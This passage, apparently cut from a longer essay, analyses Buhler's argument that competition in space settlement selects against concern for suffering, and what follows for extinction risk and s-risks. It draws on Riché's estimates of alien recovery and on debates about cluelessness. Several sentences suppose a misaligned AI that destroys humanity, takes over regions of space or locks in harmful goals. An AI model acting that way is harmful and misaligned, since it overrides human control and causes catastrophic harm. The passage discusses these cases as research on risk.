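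**Corrupted values and near misses.** Humane agents have more to lose if their values drift or a malevolent actor tampers with them. A near miss, in which an AI ends up with almost the right goals, could be much worse for them than complete failure, because a small error may be enough to make an agent that knows how to create happy minds create suffering ones. Designing protections would delay humane agents once, and checking every new generation of probes would keep slowing them down. But positive utilitarians would also want to protect their probes, since a corrupted probe might create nothing they value. Humane agents are therefore disadvantaged only by the extra protection they need, which could take little time and few resources if error correction works as well as Shulman expects.

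Buhler observes that people who care about suffering today often doubt that settling space would be good. He thinks the same may be true of our successors and of aliens, which would make it hard for selection to remove the doubt without also removing the concern. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011), Brian Tomasik argues that space colonization is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values guide it. Agents who stayed home because of such a view would gain no territory at all, while those who merely took longer to decide would face a one-off delay. However, the correlation among people today is weak evidence about aliens, and it need not hold for agents who also place great value on happy lives.

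Humane agents may worry more about causing suffering than about failing to prevent it. This would be a lasting handicap, because each new settlement could make them responsible for more suffering. It would also weaken their motive to reach stars before the positive utilitarians do, since they would feel less responsible for what their rivals did there. Agents who gave equal weight to causing and allowing suffering would keep that motive. Competition might therefore favour their kind of concern for suffering, rather than eliminate all such concern.

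Between distant civilizations, a lasting handicap does more damage than a delay, but a civilization that was 10% slower throughout would lose only about 5% of its stretch of the line in the example above. Large losses require a refusal to expand, rivals that start close together, or competition that repeats over many generations. The last two are more likely within a civilization, so the curse probably matters more there, unless value lock-in ends the competition first.

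### Joining the expanders

Humane agents within a civilization might avoid the race by joining the positive utilitarians and pushing them to be more careful. Buhler expects them to try but mostly fail because, like the "safe grabbers", they would slow the project down, so the others would expel them or they would change their own values.

This assumes that humane agents contribute little to the project besides delay. They might also bring skills, money, political support or a promise not to obstruct it. Positive utilitarians have nothing against preventing suffering, so they should accept any safeguard if they gain more from such help than they lose from the safeguard. Tomasik recommends a bargain in which people who want to reduce suffering let others pursue their dreams of settling space in exchange for stronger safety measures. Such a bargain would work best early, while the humane agents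 still had something to offer, and it would need a way to hold the expanders to their promises once they no longer needed help. Buhler's prediction is most plausible where nobody can enforce such an agreement.

Guthmann suggests that humane agents might not need to join the expanders. Guthmann guesses that if a valuable island appeared in the middle of the ocean, it would become international territory because no country would let another claim it. Under the right political conditions, a government could likewise stop its members from settling space without permission, even if it settled none itself. It might also send out military probes to guard other regions without filling them with sentient beings.

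A guard probe would weaken the link between territory and suffering. Humane agents could take control of a region quickly, keep positive utilitarians out, and decide later whether to create anything there. They would still have to avoid conflict and prevent suffering in the probes' own programs, but they would not need to know how to build a happy society before setting out. Guthmann recognized that a government might be unable to stop the expansion after losing control even briefly, and that much depends on each side's technology. Guthmann therefore wanted Buhler to consider several levels of technology instead of assuming that advanced AI could do almost anything.

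### Ways that concern for suffering could help

Buhler asked readers whether agents who care about suffering might be among the grabbiest. Will Aldred suggested that those who care most about it might use drastic means to stop others from expanding. Buhler had not really considered this, but answered that his replies about postponement and joining might partly apply. He added that selection for such values within a civilization seemed more complex and fragile than selection for agents who care mainly about creating good things.

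Another commenter questioned whether effort spent on moral aims makes agents less successful. The commenter's impression was that religious people are happier and healthier and have more children, even though they devote much effort to practices that aren't meant to help them survive. Buhler replied that religions would probably have spread much less successfully if their followers had cared more about the suffering of the people they were trying to convert. Neither offered firm evidence. Both could be right, because a moral code can strengthen the group that follows it while leaving outsiders unprotected.

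The same distinction matters for the argument that concern for others helps groups coordinate. A commenter argued that humans are both the most moral species and the dominant one, and that moral progress has come from ever larger systems of cooperation, often backed by punishment. Another commenter replied that people can cooperate extremely well while neglecting or fighting those outside their group, and gave factory farming as an example. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that only civilizations that learn to live with other groups in mutual respect will survive long enough to settle much of the galaxy. If that is true, selection could favour restraint towards anyone able to fight back. Such restraint would give less protection to animals or suffering subroutines, which can neither threaten a civilization nor cooperate with it. The argument that open societies win because they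 correct their errors, which draws on David Deutsch, has a similar limit.

The number of routes to technological completion also matters. The commenter who raised this point suggested suffering subroutines as a more realistic obstacle than covering half of one's planets with computer chips. If every route required these subroutines, a civilization that refused to create them could not catch up by waiting.

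Even a single route would not necessarily eliminate concern for suffering. The commenter expected two kinds of civilization to take it: those that don't care about suffering, and those that do but are willing to cause some to claim resources before their rivals. Humane agents with a disvalue penalty of 2/10 could belong to the second kind, since they would still count the result as good overall. After reaching technological completion, they could replace the subroutines with painless ones, if any existed. A single route would therefore select strongly against agents that absolutely refuse to cause suffering, but much less strongly against those willing to prevent it once the race was over. The commenter proposed working out what technological completion requires as a first step towards settling the question.

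## Consequences for extinction risk and suffering risk

In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, Buhler concludes from the Upside-focused Colonist Curse that longtermists should put less weight on preventing some kinds of human extinction and more on preventing s-risks. The first conclusion holds only if expanding humans and expanding aliens would do similarly valuable things with space. The second needs less similarity, but it requires that whoever controls space will neglect suffering and that people today can do something lasting about it.

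### Human and alien settlement

Maxwell Tabarrok's *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022) questions the assumption, made in most arguments for preventing extinction, that the universe would be morally empty without us. If intelligent life is common nearby and its welfare matters as much as ours, another civilization will replace humanity after our extinction, and humanity's expansion will mostly take space from other civilizations.

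Whoever settles space in our place could still be worse than our descendants. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that we should prefer settlement by our descendants to settlement by other agents, whether we expect our descendants to do good or harm. They admit that we can only guess whether aliens, or a species that evolved on Earth after us, would be more compassionate than humans. But they assume that the values we would hold after ideal reflection depend partly on human culture or the human brain. Our descendants would then share more of those values than aliens would, and would have the technology to act on them.

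Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with two people. Ana expects human settlement to be bad and alien settlement to be worse. Chris expects human settlement to be good and alien settlement to be either less good or bad. Suppose aliens would take everything humanity left behind. To use invented numbers, if Ana values human settlement at −10 and alien settlement at −20, preventing extinction gains 10. If Chris values them at 10 and 5, preventing extinction gains 5, compared with 10 in an otherwise empty universe. If Chris instead values alien settlement at −5, preventing extinction gains 15. Taking aliens into account therefore gives pessimists like Ana a clear reason to favour preventing extinction more than they did, but it could make optimists like Chris favour it more or less.

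Buhler accepts that humans are probably preferable to aliens in futures where civilizations stay small. In the largest futures, however, selection will have favoured expansion in both humans and aliens, so Buhler expects both to care little about suffering. If Ana values human and alien settlement both at −10, and Chris values both at 10, neither benefits from preventing human extinction. Buhler also rejects the assumption that the values we would hold on reflection depend on our being human.

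Buhler limits this conclusion in several ways. If sentience is rare among civilizations, grabby humans may be more likely than grabby aliens to create pleasure. The conclusion also applies only to impartial people, who do not value something more just because humans made it. If humanity's future would have been good, some value would be lost while space lay empty, because aliens would arrive later than humans. Finally, the conclusion does not cover every AI catastrophe. Extinction in a pandemic would leave the region to others, but a misaligned AI might take it over and prevent other civilizations from arising there, or force arriving aliens to compromise with it.

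### The dispute over convergence

One commenter on the post reconstructed Buhler's argument about extinction in four steps:

1. If humanity fails to take control of its region of space, another grabby civilization probably will.
2. If humanity does take control, it will have become grabby.
3. If humanity becomes grabby, its values will probably not differ much from those of the civilization that would have replaced it.
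4. Therefore, it makes little moral difference whether humanity takes control.

The commenter accepted the first two steps but found the third unsupported. That step requires selection to be one of the main influences on a civilization's values, and it requires civilizations that start with very different values to end up with morally similar ones. The commenter doubted both. The long-term future is hard to predict, so one should not assume without evidence that any single factor will dominate it. Such evidence could be a demonstration that the same factor explains much of history. Strong selection also often produces diverse results, as biological and cultural evolution have both done under fairly uniform pressures.

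Another commenter replied that a single trait is much easier to predict than a whole way of life. Someone who saw only a picture of a rainforest could not guess which animals lived there, but could reasonably guess that most were selfish, because nearly every known species cares at most about close relatives. Selection could likewise produce very different civilizations that all neglect suffering.

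This reply supports Buhler's conclusion about s-risks better than his conclusion about extinction. Two civilizations could be equally indifferent to suffering while one fills its galaxies with happy minds and the other with machines that feel nothing. Anyone who values happiness would care a great deal which one won.

The third step is also stronger than the argument needs. Suppose humans would create 2 units of value, and their replacements would create either 1 or 3, with equal probability. The replacements are certain to differ from humans, but their expected value is the same, so an impartial person who maximizes expected value has no reason to prefer either. The commenter who had criticized the third step agreed with this correction. Diverse outcomes are then much less damaging to Buhler's argument, but the dispute becomes whether humans are better or worse than the average grabby civilization.

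The evidence on that point is thin and mixed. In passages that Maxime Riché (2025) quotes in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Brian Tomasik suggests that humans are unusually compassionate, but adds that minds modelled on ours might experience more of what we would recognize as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, notes that humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to strangers and some animals, but have also committed genocide and built factory farms. DiGiovanni adds that our sample is only one species.

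### How much would other civilizations recover?

Riché's introduction opens a series of posts that divides the question into two hypotheses. The "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" holds that other civilizations would claim most of the resources humanity could have claimed. The "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" holds that they would create about as much value per unit of resources as humanity would.

If r is the share of resources that others would recover, and q is the value they would create per unit relative to humanity, the share of value lost if humanity never expands is

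1 − rq.

This assumes that humanity's expansion would be good overall. If others recovered 84% of the resources and used them equally well, extinction would lose 0.16 of the value of that expansion. If they used them half as well, it would lose 0.58. Preventing extinction would then be more than three times as valuable, even with the same number of aliens.

The 84% figure comes from another post in the series, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, where Riché derived it by measuring areas on a graph from Tristan Cook's 2022 model. A more conservative figure, 64%, comes from Lukas Finnveden's 2019 estimate that 36% of the resources would be lost. Both figures depend on a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it indicates about the actions of others. In a sufficiently large universe, exact copies of us exist elsewhere and make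 the same choices, and Riché counts the effects of all their choices together.

This changes which possible universes matter most to the decision. A universe with many civilizations is likely to contain more of our copies than a nearly empty one, so it receives more weight, but the weight falls again where civilizations are so common that few copies would see an empty sky. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of our own action, so it gives most weight to universes where humanity is alone, because humanity's descendants could claim the most there. In those universes, nobody else would recover what humanity left. Riché accepts that the saturation hypothesis is "mostly incorrect" under causal decision theory, with upper limits for r of 50% from Cook's work and 1% from Finnveden's.

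| Value of r | Basis | Loss if q = 1 | Loss if q = 0.9 | Loss if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | Cook's model, evidential | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 0.64 | Finnveden's estimate, evidential | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | Upper limit from Cook, causal | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | Upper limit from Finnveden, causal | 0.99 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

The 84% is therefore an average for making decisions, weighted by how much our choices matter in each possible universe. It is not a forecast that aliens will take 84% of our region, and someone who rejects evidential decision theory has little reason to use it.

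Riché also discusses factors that the estimate leaves out. If humanity died out, Earth might produce another spacefaring species during its remaining one or two billion habitable years, which would raise r even in a universe without aliens. On the other hand, stars would keep burning out until someone arrived. A rough allowance for this lowers the 84% to about 79%.

In a 2023 exchange that Riché quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that one could reasonably put the chance of aliens eventually settling our region at 90%, and expect them to create similar value. If they did settle it, preventing human extinction would affect how the region's resources were used, but not whether they were used. Toby Ord, another philosopher who works on existential risk, replied that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

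### How similar would they be?

Riché's case for similarity rests partly on grounds other than the selection that Buhler describes. Riché starts from a principle of mediocrity, under which we should expect humanity to create about as much value as other spacefaring civilizations unless we have evidence that it is unusual. Riché then describes pressures that act before a civilization reaches space. Only some chemistries and planets can produce intelligent life quickly, and evolution may repeatedly favour cooperation in social species. Economic and technological competition then narrows the group of people who shape a civilization's expansion.

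Riché admits that this case omits the arguments against similarity, and many of the pressures have uncertain effects on values, since cooperative societies can still neglect outsiders. Riché guesses that other civilizations would create 95–99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity. Combining a slightly more cautious 90% with the 84% for resources, Riché concludes that others would replace about three-quarters of the value of humanity's expansion. Much of this result comes from the starting assumption, so the figures are less certain than their precision suggests.

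An astrobiologist who commented on the introduction considered such estimates too speculative to guide large donations. The commenter also worried that aliens might behave intelligently without being conscious, and wanted a perfect theory of consciousness to test them with before letting them inherit the universe. Riché replied that if consciousness strongly affects behaviour, evolution probably favours it elsewhere too. If it has no effect on behaviour, human consciousness gives us little reason to expect our artificial descendants to be conscious. This argument reduces the advantage of human settlement but does not remove it, because consciousness could affect behaviour somewhat and still be only one of several routes to intelligence.

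Another critic objected that people today can influence humanity's future but not the future of aliens. Riché answered that the similarity hypothesis concerns how much value each civilization will create, not how much control we have over it. But control can change the comparison, because improving humanity's future makes its survival more valuable. Suppose that humanity and its replacements would each create 1 unit of value per unit of resources, and that the replacements would recover 84% of the resources. Humanity's absence would then lose 0.16 units of value. If work today made humanity's future 25% better, the loss would rise to 1.25 − 0.84 = 0.41.

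### Changing priorities

If both of Riché's hypotheses are roughly true, improving humanity's expansion matters more than making it more likely. Suppose there is a 40% chance that humanity expands with good values, a 40% chance that it expands and creates nothing of value, and a 20% chance that it never expands. A project that prevents extinction might split the last 20% equally between the two kinds of expansion, raising the chance of a good one from 40% to 50%. However, if aliens would otherwise have settled the region equally well on average, the project gains nothing, because they would have created as much value in humanity's absence. A project that improves the values of an expanding humanity would still help.

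Riché also suggests making misaligned AIs less likely to settle space, for example by training early systems to prefer not to. Developers could remove this preference later if the systems remained correctable. An AI that destroyed humanity but didn't settle space would leave it to other civilizations. The proposal makes sense only if those civilizations exist and would use space better than the AI would.

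Work on extinction risk can also prevent global catastrophes that humanity would survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to cause such a catastrophe than to kill everyone. They roughly estimate that preventing these catastrophes has half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. Aliens would not replace a civilization that survived, so the possibility of replacement does not reduce this benefit. Strong selection might reduce it, though, by overriding any damage a catastrophe did to the survivors' values.

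Other longtermists have moved towards improving the future for reasons unrelated to selection among aliens. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes ways to improve the future if humanity survives, including delaying large-scale space settlement and making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. A rule binding everyone could stop the race within our civilization that Buhler fears, and the delay would lose little territory if alien rivals were very far away. But Forethought warns that governments do not take such proposals seriously, because they think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely in the next few decades.

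Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes a broader shift towards AI risks other than extinction. Possible explanations include better prospects for aligning AI, faster AI progress, worries about government in the United States, and social influences among longtermists. The shift is therefore poor evidence that Buhler's argument has persuaded people.

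### The case for working on suffering

Buhler's second conclusion rests on comparative advantage. If our successors and aliens care about creating good things but not about avoiding suffering, people today can rely on them for the good things and should concentrate on avoiding suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains that neglect matters because when few people work on a problem, they are less likely to have used up the best opportunities. But the guide also notes that work with other aims, such as making politics less polarized, may reduce s-risks, so the problem may be less neglected than it looks.

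Riché raised a different difficulty in a comment on Buhler's post. A stronger curse leaves agents who care about suffering with fewer resources, which might reduce the risk of conflicts that cause suffering, plausibly because threatening to create suffering puts little pressure on an opponent who does not mind it. S-risks could then become both more neglected and less likely.

Buhler answered that the curse affects only "late" s-risks, which occur after selection has had time to work, and that its effect depends on its strength. If the curse is extreme, agents come to value suffering, perhaps as a necessary part of life, and every kind of late s-risk becomes more neglected and more likely. If it is strong, agents are roughly indifferent to suffering. Conflicts then seem less likely to cause it, but this does not apply to near misses or to suffering that agents create as a side effect of pursuing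 other goals. If it is weak, agents still care about suffering, but much less than we do, and Buhler does not know how this would affect conflicts. Riché's objection therefore works best against the strong form, and only for suffering caused by conflict.

A more serious problem is that the selection Buhler predicts might undo anything done now. Growth advantages compound, so if activists persuaded some settlers to take precautions that slowed their growth, those settlers could hold a negligible share of resources after 1,000 generations. But if the precautions slowed growth by only 0.001% per generation, the settlers would fall behind by only about 1% over that time. The most durable work might therefore be research into precautions that barely slow growth.

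Buhler's own example is an effective safeguard against near misses, which would save AIs that focus on creating good things from devoting many resources to preventing suffering. They would not adopt it merely because it used few resources, since an agent that is indifferent to suffering has no reason to take even a precaution that uses none. Such an agent might still want a safeguard against near misses to protect its own goals, but it would not accept a painless program that worked less well.

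The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two other ways present work could have lasting effects. One is to steer the world away from "persistent states" that make s-risks likely, such as one where a powerful AI has locked in harmful goals. The other is to put future people in a better position to prevent s-risks, for example by spreading norms against actions that risk immense suffering.

Neither an early value lock-in nor lasting norms fits easily with a strong curse within our civilization. A lock-in could preserve today's work, but it would also stop the selection that was supposed to make future people neglect suffering. Without a lock-in, that selection could continue, but it could also remove the norms. Selection between civilizations avoids this conflict, since humanity could lock in concern for suffering while aliens evolved without it. Today's work would then protect the regions humanity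 controlled, but would do nothing about suffering elsewhere.

There are also good reasons, independent of the curse, to reduce s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that many moral views support preventing severe suffering even when they differ about what is good. An AI that locked in harmful goals in the near future could cause an s-risk long before competition in space had changed anyone's values.

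### Cluelessness about the alien counterfactual

Buhler has since become more doubtful that anyone can tell whether reducing extinction risk is good in the long run. In *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Buhler (2025) argues that the answer depends on many factors, including aliens, and that no argument shows how to weigh them. Two experts who knew the same arguments could disagree because their intuitions differed. Buhler suggests that evolution may have made people optimistic about human survival, whether or not the optimism is justified, because optimists had more children. This would be a reason to distrust the optimism, but it would not support pessimism.

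In the comments, Cody Fenwick replied that nobody has shown that people inherit such beliefs or that evolution favoured them. Buhler answered that the selection effect seemed trivially true and that the real question was how strong it was, much as Buhler had said of the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that if beliefs based on judgment calls are never justified, we cannot even justify believing that the external world exists. This is a strong objection to a ban on all judgment calls, but Buhler worries only that we have no way to check these particular ones.

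In another discussion, Buhler said he was clueless about whether a civilization that replaced ours would be better or worse. Selection against concern for suffering was one consideration, but there could be many others, including some that nobody has thought of. Being clueless in this sense means having a credence that covers a range, say from 20% to 80%. After new evidence, a clueless person might move to between 25% and 85% and still be unable to say which answer is more likely, whereas any small piece of evidence should lead someone at exactly 50% to favor one answer.

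Riché and Buhler therefore draw different conclusions from similar ignorance. Riché takes it as a reason to expect aliens and humans to create about equal value, which puts q close to 1. Buhler later held that q cannot be given any single value. If q could be anywhere from −1 to 2, and others recovered 84% of the resources, the value of humanity's expansion could be anywhere from 1.84 to −0.68, so even its sign would be unknown. A commenter on Riché's introduction similarly argued that someone with such indeterminate beliefs cannot call any intervention that affects extinction risk good or bad for total welfare.

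On this view, the 2023 argument identifies a factor relevant to comparing humans with aliens, but it cannot settle that comparison or justify moving money away from preventing extinction. It might be more useful for work on s-risks, where a robust prediction that future agents will neglect suffering would help even without a full ranking of civilizations. Buhler has allowed that arguments from unavoidable selection effects are among the few that might hold up despite considerations nobody has thought of. But work on s-risks also has unpredictable long-term effects, including on whether humanity survives. When long-term effects give no clear guidance, Buhler tentatively prefers to set them aside and help animals that are suffering now.
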